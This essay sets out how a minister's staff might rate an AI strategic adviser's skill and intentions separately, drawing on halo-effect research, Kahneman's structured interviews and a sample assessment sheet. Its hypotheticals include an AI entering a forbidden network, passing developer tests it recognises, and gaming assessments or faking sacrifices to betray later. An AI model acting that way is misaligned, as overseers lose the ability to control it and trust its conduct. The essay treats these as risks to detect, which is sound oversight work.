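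### An AI agent that says it values honesty

A few researchers have tried to calibrate trust through something other than ability. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories in food from pictures, with the help of an AI agent. For each dish, participants chose whether to rely on the agent or on themselves.

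The agent used four kinds of explanation. The plain version gave its data source, estimate and answer in about 55 words. The other three averaged 125 to 130 words, and each began by stating a principle. In the honesty version, the agent said that honesty was important and described how unsure it was. In the transparency version, it explained how it had reached its decision. In the fairness version, it described possible bias in its data. For example, it might warn that only Western annotators, none of them chefs, had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

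Mehrotra and colleagues count a participant's trust as appropriate when she believes the agent is better at the task than she is, the agent is in fact at least as good, and she chooses it. Her trust is also appropriate when she rightly believes she is at least as good as the agent and relies on herself. She overtrusts the agent if she trusts and chooses it when she would have done better alone. Mehrotra and colleagues put trusting one party but choosing the other in a separate category, inconsistency.

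The fairness explanations led to appropriate trust more often than the honesty or transparency explanations did. How much people said they trusted the agent rose and recovered best with the honesty explanations, so a developer who measured only self-reported trust would have wrongly chosen those over the fairness explanations.

Mehrotra and colleagues define the agent's trustworthiness as how well it performs the task, so they measure accuracy about ability. Participants could earn a perfect score without learning whether the agent was honest or fair. The fairness version probably did well because it contained useful information about calories. For example, knowing that no chef had labelled the curry is a good reason to doubt the calorie figure.

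The agent's integrity never varied either. The researchers wrote the declarations themselves, and a dishonest agent could have printed the same words. Testing whether such explanations make trust in integrity more accurate would require comparing an agent that keeps to its declared principles with one that makes the same declarations and breaks them. If participants trusted both equally, the declarations would be worthless as evidence of integrity.

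Mehrotra and colleagues reasonably argue that most earlier work on appropriate trust considered only ability. They leave benevolence aside because it depends on a bond that grows over time, and people's dealings with AI agents are often short. The minister has had her system for eighteen months, so that reason doesn't apply to her.

Other findings suggest that people's opinion of a machine's intentions is easy to raise. Esterwood and Robert tested ways of repairing trust after a robot or other system makes a mistake, such as apologies and promises to do better. These generally raised people's view of the system's benevolence and integrity without changing their view of its ability. Jensen and colleagues found that people thought more human-like systems were more benevolent, though they didn't rely on them any differently. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust unwarranted when it comes from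 cues like human likeness, which have no bearing on how reliable the system is. By the same reasoning, trust in a system's motives is unwarranted when it comes from an apology, which has no bearing on the system's aims.

### When better calibration could make things worse

Suppose the ministry installs a calibration programme that shows the minister the system's accuracy on every kind of task and gives her feedback on every decision, and her view of its skill becomes correct. If she judges like the participants in the halo experiments, her view of its motives may change as well.

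Calibration can raise or lower a leader's trust in an AI adviser's motives, depending on where she starts. If she has been overrating the system, she will think less of its skill and perhaps, through the same halo effect, trust its motives a little less. But Wischnewski and colleagues report that in some studies people overtrusted unreliable systems and undertrusted very reliable ones. For an outstanding AI strategist, then, calibration would often mean raising trust. If the link that Mao and colleagues found between perceived intelligence and perceived benevolence were causal, raising her opinion of the system's skill by one standard deviation would raise her opinion of its benevolence by about half a standard deviation. A dashboard that accurately showed the system's skill would then have made her view of its motives less accurate, or at least more confident without new evidence.

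However, a leader who has learned to ask "good at what?" about every function of a system may be more inclined to ask what the system is for. Someone who trusts its fuel estimates more than its forecasts has already stopped thinking of it as simply good. It is unclear whether that habit extends to questioning its motives.

Researchers noticed a similar danger long before language models. According to a review by Mehrotra and colleagues, Knee and Schryver studied operators of what were then called intelligent machines. They argued that a machine's consistent, reliable performance on tasks the operator didn't fully understand could encourage "blind reliance", in which the operator accepts what the machine does without questioning its intent or motives.

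A direct test would improve people's calibration on a system's skill and then ask what they thought of its purpose. The overview of results by Wischnewski and colleagues includes no such test, but it covers only the main trends in the 96 studies, and their search ended in November 2022, so someone may have run one since. The closest result in the overview is from Fahim and colleagues, who found that people's hostility towards a system helped to explain the link between its reliability and how much integrity they thought it had. People therefore seem to have judged how principled a machine was partly by how well it worked. Hostility didn't explain the corresponding links with ability or benevolence, so this is only slight support for the worry that people mistake competence for benevolence.

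A recent experiment hints at something similar with human advisers. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with an academic adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and either he or an AI assistant corrected the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable, but those who had seen the mistake rated the adviser lower on a single scale covering expertise, integrity and benevolence.

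We can't tell from a combined score whether they thought him careless, dishonest or just less expert. The AI assistant gained no significant trust by catching the mistake. This is weak evidence against the idea that every display of competence earns a machine good will, since the assistant made only a single correction to a timetable.

Researchers could use existing data for an initial test of whether people who learn that a system is more accurate than they thought also come to think better of its purpose. Many calibration studies varied a system's reliability or what people knew about it, and many used questionnaires with separate items on performance and purpose. The test depends on whether the authors still have the raw answers.

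## Judging skill and intentions separately

A questionnaire with separate items for performance and purpose doesn't guarantee separate judgements, because the same person usually answers both from one overall impression of the system. Thorndike saw this happen when commanders rated their officers on separate qualities. He recommended that observers report evidence instead of ratings, and that a rater then judge each quality after seeing only the evidence about it.

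An aide in the minister's office would write "warned on 3 March that the bridge was closed" rather than "reliable" or "loyal". One person would read all the notes on how well the plans worked, and another would read all the notes on whose interests the plans served.

If the ministry can't spare two readers, one rater can judge everybody on one quality before starting on the next, as *Procedures in employment psychology* suggested. This is now called horizontal scoring. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, about applications to an occupational therapy course, cites research in which horizontal scoring produced less halo than scoring one whole application at a time. The minister has only one system to score, but her staff could still go through all forty matters, judging skill one week and intentions the next.

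### Kahneman's army interviews

The best-known test of scoring traits one at a time took place in the Israeli army in the mid-1950s. Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on judgement, was then a lieutenant of about 21. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), interviewers used to chat with each recruit for fifteen minutes and then decide where he belonged. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, as quoted by Business Insider, Kahneman called this method "almost useless for predicting the future success of recruits".

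Kahneman chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride". Interviewers asked factual questions about one trait, scored it and moved on to the next. They hated this because they were clever people who had learned to rely on their clinical intuition. Kahneman told Duke in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman* that one of them complained, "You are turning us into robots". As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after giving all six scores and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

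A few months later, reports on the recruits' performance showed that the average of the six scores predicted it better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing judgement was just as accurate as the average and added information to it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which Kahneman wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review in 2019, reports that the best predictor combined the two.

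Kahneman thought intuition worked better at the end because interviewers otherwise form an impression within minutes and spend the rest of the interview justifying it. That is plausible, but he changed several things at once, including the questions, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to separate scoring. The gain was also limited. He told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that the method was "quite a bit better" but that no prediction of performance is very good.

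A more important difference between the recruits and the minister's system is that she cannot check her hunches about its motives. The army found out how each recruit turned out, so Kahneman could check the interviewers' hunches as well as their scores. The minister can do the same only for hunches about the system's skill. Her closing intuition may be useful for judging its skill, but nobody has shown that it is worth anything for judging its motives.

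### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony adapted the army method for large decisions such as buying a company. They call it the mediating assessments protocol, because a set of separate ratings comes between the evidence and the decision. It has three steps:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the decision makers list a handful of key attributes.
2. People rate each attribute on the facts about that attribute, without being influenced by one another or by the other ratings.
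3. Nobody discusses the decision as a whole until every rating is on the table, unless a fact such as accounting fraud at the target company ends the matter.

If a board is considering an acquisition, the team investigating the target company ends each chapter of its report by rating how strongly the evidence in that chapter supports or counts against the deal. Board members go through the chapters in order and decide, first individually and then together, whether they accept each rating. They do not discuss the deal as a whole until they have finished.

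The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes how a venture capital firm tries to avoid the halo effect. Investors impressed by a product demonstration may be tempted to rate the management team's skills favourably too, so the firm now judges the product and the team's skills separately. It also rates founders by comparing them with dozens of others its investors have met, because a word like "strong" could mean different things to different people.

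The article's examples of qualities the firm rates in founders are problem-solving, technical expertise, resilience and open-mindedness. None of these shows whether a founder would cheat an investor. A ministry could follow the protocol faithfully and still not assess an adviser's intentions if nobody included them in the list of qualities to rate.

There is little direct evidence for the protocol. Members of the firm said it saved them time and had led to better decisions in several cases, but the authors expected measurable effects to take years. For support, the authors rely mostly on research into job interviews.

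### How much separate scoring helps

Structured interviews, in which employers fix the questions and scoring in advance, predict performance better than free conversation does. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) counts twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others) with this result. One of them, *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), used data from 86,311 people. The method may work for judging both skill and conduct, since the 2014 paper cites a 1997 study in which structured interviews predicted ethical behaviour.

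Structuring an interview reduces the effect of irrelevant impressions but doesn't remove it. Candidates who praise themselves or flatter the interviewer get higher ratings, and so do those who smile a lot. In a meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues report, the correlation between verbal tactics and interview ratings was .27 in loosely structured interviews and .17 in highly structured ones. For nonverbal tactics, it fell from .40 to .30.

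The timing of the scores seems to matter. Levashina and colleagues found that women and applicants from racial minorities got somewhat lower ratings than other applicants in structured interviews studied before 1996, but not in later ones. Interviewers in the earlier studies more often scored candidates at the end of the interview rather than after each answer, which might explain the difference. However, each period had only about ten studies, and employers' attitudes also changed over those years.

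Early impressions can survive even careful procedures. SocialTalent's *Structured Interviews Are Not The Safeguard You Think They Are*, a blog post from a company in the recruitment business, describes a 2016 study of a twelve-question structured interview. Scores on the earliest questions were still strongly related to the small talk beforehand. If small talk can have that effect, eighteen months of good results from an AI adviser could have a larger one on a leader's judgment of its intentions.

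Ratings with less halo aren't necessarily more accurate, either. *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, a critical review, concludes that measures of halo are unrelated to measures of rating accuracy. If the minister's staff gave the system 7 for skill and 3 for loyalty, they would seem to be judging the two separately, but the 3 could be as baseless as a 7 for loyalty would have been. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (2026) points out that agreement between assessors shows that ratings are consistent but can't by itself show that they are accurate.

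### An assessment sheet for an AI strategist

So the minister's staff need separate columns for skill and intentions, and a rule for what may go in the intentions column. A good rule is to ask of each event whether a skilled adviser with other aims would have done the same, which is an informal way of estimating the likelihood ratio. If the answer is yes, the event does not belong in the intentions column, however impressive it was.

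Here is how a sheet might look with five sample entries.

| What happened | Evidence on ability | Evidence on intentions | Would a skilled adviser with other aims have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its plan won a campaign to retake an island, with few losses | Strong | None | Yes, unless the victory hurt whoever it serves |
| It warned that the minister's favourite offensive would fail, which made her furious | Some, once her generals had confirmed the flaw | Some | Not if it aimed to please her. Yes if it served the enemy, who would want her to cancel the offensive |
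| It taught her staff to plan convoys without it | A little | Some, in its favour | Probably not if it aimed to stay in use. Yes if convoys were of no value to it |
| It entered a network that its instructions put off limits, and found a faster route | Some | Strong, against its integrity | Yes, and more readily than an adviser that keeps to its instructions |
| It reported a small error in its own fuel estimate before anyone noticed | Slight, against | Hardly any | Often, since admitting a small error costs little and earns credit |

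The campaign is the biggest event on the sheet, and it adds nothing to the intentions column. Staff will find this hard to accept.

The warning shows why "other aims" is too vague on its own. An adviser that wanted the minister's favour would have kept quiet, so she can worry less about flattery. But an adviser working for the country she was about to attack would gladly have given the same warning. Staff should therefore record which aims each event is evidence against. Then, when the system proposes moving brigades off the northern border, the minister can search the record for evidence that it isn't serving the neighbour, and she may find none.

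The best evidence in the system's favor is probably that it taught the staff to plan convoys, since this meant giving up some influence. The training is valuable whatever the motive, because the ministry can now check or replace the system's convoy plans.

People will be most tempted to excuse the breach because the route was faster. A devoted system might break a rule to get supplies through, so the breach is weaker evidence about the system's benevolence than about its integrity. But the minister now knows that the system might not stay within the limits she sets. The entry should quote the instruction exactly, since an ambiguous order would make the breach a misunderstanding.

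Developers also test their models' conduct directly, for example by checking whether a model exceeds its authority to finish a task. The results belong on the sheet, with the same question beside them, because a model with other aims might recognise the test and pass it.

### Assessors who haven't seen the results

Telling assessors to ignore the system's successes probably won't be enough, since few of the students Nisbett and Wilson questioned noticed the halo effect in their own ratings. It is safer if the people who judge intentions don't know how the system's plans turned out.

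Assessors judging the system's intentions would see what the leader asked for, what instructions the system had, and which options it offered and left out, but not whether the plan worked. For example, if a system broke an instruction by using a forbidden network and this led to a faster route, an assessor who knew about the route might call the breach initiative, while one who didn't would see only that the system broke an instruction.

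The difficulty is that everyone in the ministry will know about a victory on an island. The assessors can avoid this by scoring each recommendation before its outcome is known and sealing the score. They will still know the system's reputation, but the latest success can't affect their view of the advice that produced it.

Employers seldom keep interviewers apart even when hiring people, because it is inconvenient and interviewers like to talk to each other. Levashina and colleagues analysed descriptions of 104 structured interviews and found that only 4% included a rule against interviewers discussing candidates between interviews.

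Outcomes are sometimes evidence about motives, so the assessors should learn the outcomes once they have sealed their scores. Somebody should then check who gained from each failure. One failure that helped the neighbour means little, but if five of the system's six failures helped him, the minister has a problem that an 85% success rate would hide.

### Tying authority to the weaker score

Kahneman's army average lets one trait make up for another, which is reasonable for recruits because an unsociable but very punctual soldier may still do well. The hiring advice in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* works similarly. As Ross Clennett's *Recruiters have much to thank Daniel Kahneman for although its mostly ignored* (2024) relays it, you add up the six scores and hire the candidate with the highest total, even if you prefer another.

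An AI strategist's skill doesn't make up for bad intentions. It makes them more dangerous, because a disloyal adviser who plans well can do more damage than one who plans badly. Good intentions don't make up for incompetence either.

Suppose the ministry recognises four levels of authority. At level 1 the system drafts options that staff check in full. At level 2 it recommends plans whose main steps they can check. At level 3 the minister may act on plans that nobody can check in time, and at level 4 the system gives orders without her approval. If the system scores 4 for skill and 2 for intentions, the average of 3 would let her move the brigades, but the lower score of 2 would not.

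Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend something close to this for attributes that matter more than the rest. They advise against treating all ratings equally and suggest evaluating the make-or-break attributes first. They also advise against fixed weights, because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition. A minister might well reject a fixed ceiling for the same reason. She could keep the power to override it, as long as she writes down her reason before learning the result.

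### Empty columns

One objection is that scoring skill and intentions separately can't create evidence about intentions. If the system's interests have never visibly diverged from the minister's, even the most careful assessors will have no basis for scoring its intentions.

That is true, but an empty column is more useful than one filled with convoys. She can see from it that her forty matters haven't tested the system's motives, and what kind of evidence would. For example, she can ask the system to plan an operation without the manufacturer's drones, or to write instructions that would let her staff work without the system.

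People dislike leaving blanks. Kahneman remarked to Duke that people will answer if you ask them how tall a building in New York would have to be to match a man's intelligence. He meant this as a point in favour of rating scales, which people find easier to use than probabilities. But it also means that a general who has no idea whether the system is loyal can comfortably give it 6 out of 7. The sheet should therefore require an event to support every score, as Thorndike wanted, and accept "no evidence" as an entry.

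To answer the question about other aims, assessors have to roughly estimate a probability, and Kahneman is right that people find this hard. They will disagree about what a disloyal adviser would do, but they can at least argue about it openly, which they can't do with a score of 6 out of 7.

### An adviser that learns the sheet

A more troubling objection is that a clever adviser could work out what earns a good assessment and do it, for instance by giving unwelcome warnings if those count in its favour.

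Job interviews give some idea of the problem. Levashina and colleagues report four studies in which telling candidates what the interviewers were assessing led to higher ratings. Those ratings may be deserved, since candidates who know what an interviewer wants can recall more relevant experience, and in some of these studies the ratings became more accurate. But in another study, candidates who were better at guessing the criteria got higher ratings, and a disloyal adviser would use that same ability.

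Keeping the sheet away from the system would help, though a strategist that reads thousands of ministry documents might find it or infer its contents. The better defence is to give credit only for conduct that would leave a disloyal adviser worse off. Such an adviser can fake a warning without losing anything, but if it gives up its influence over convoys to look loyal, it no longer has that influence.

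Even a real sacrifice is limited evidence of loyalty, because the enemy in Sobel's model would make a small one to set up a bigger betrayal later. An adviser's recorded sacrifices therefore can't justify giving it authority over decisions that would matter far more to a disloyal adviser than anything it has given up. This is a serious restriction, because few tests require an adviser to give up something it would value as much as a province.

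### The cost of withholding trust

The most worrying objection for a minister is that caution can lose wars. If the AI adviser really is loyal and plans better than her generals, people will die when she refuses its advice.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that her generals' plans succeed 60% of the time on decisions like the border, a loyal system's 85% and a disloyal one's 10%. If the system is loyal, she would expect about ten more failures over forty such decisions by always following the generals than by following the system. Even if she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is disloyal, following it gives her a 70% chance of success (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 60% for the generals.

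Whether a 20% chance of disloyalty is reason enough to refuse depends on how much worse a betrayal would be than an ordinary failure. If an ordinary failure counts as a loss of 1 and a betrayal as a loss of *L*, her average loss from following the generals is 0.4. Her average loss from following the system is 0.12 for honest failures plus 0.18 × *L* for betrayals. The two are equal when *L* is about 1.6, so if a betrayal would be twice as bad as an ordinary failure, she should follow her generals. A betrayal might well be that bad, because an enemy who knows which brigades are leaving can be ready to cross the border behind them.

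If she thought the chance of disloyalty was only 2%, a betrayal would have to be about 14 times as bad as an ordinary failure before she should refuse to use the planner. Good evidence about intentions therefore has military value, because it lets her use a better planner on decisions where she would otherwise have to do without it. A ministry that spends nothing on that evidence must either accept a large risk of betrayal or give up much of the planner's benefit.

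She also has options in between obeying the system and ignoring it. She could move one brigade, or ask for the best plan that keeps both within a day's march of the border. Her generals can check the distance, the roads and the fuel themselves. That plan would probably be worse for the coast if the system is loyal, but she would lose less if it isn't.

None of this will help if her staff start the sheet with four hours left. They would have to make entries as events happen, and score the system's intentions during the months when it is only planning convoys and nobody sees a need for the scores.
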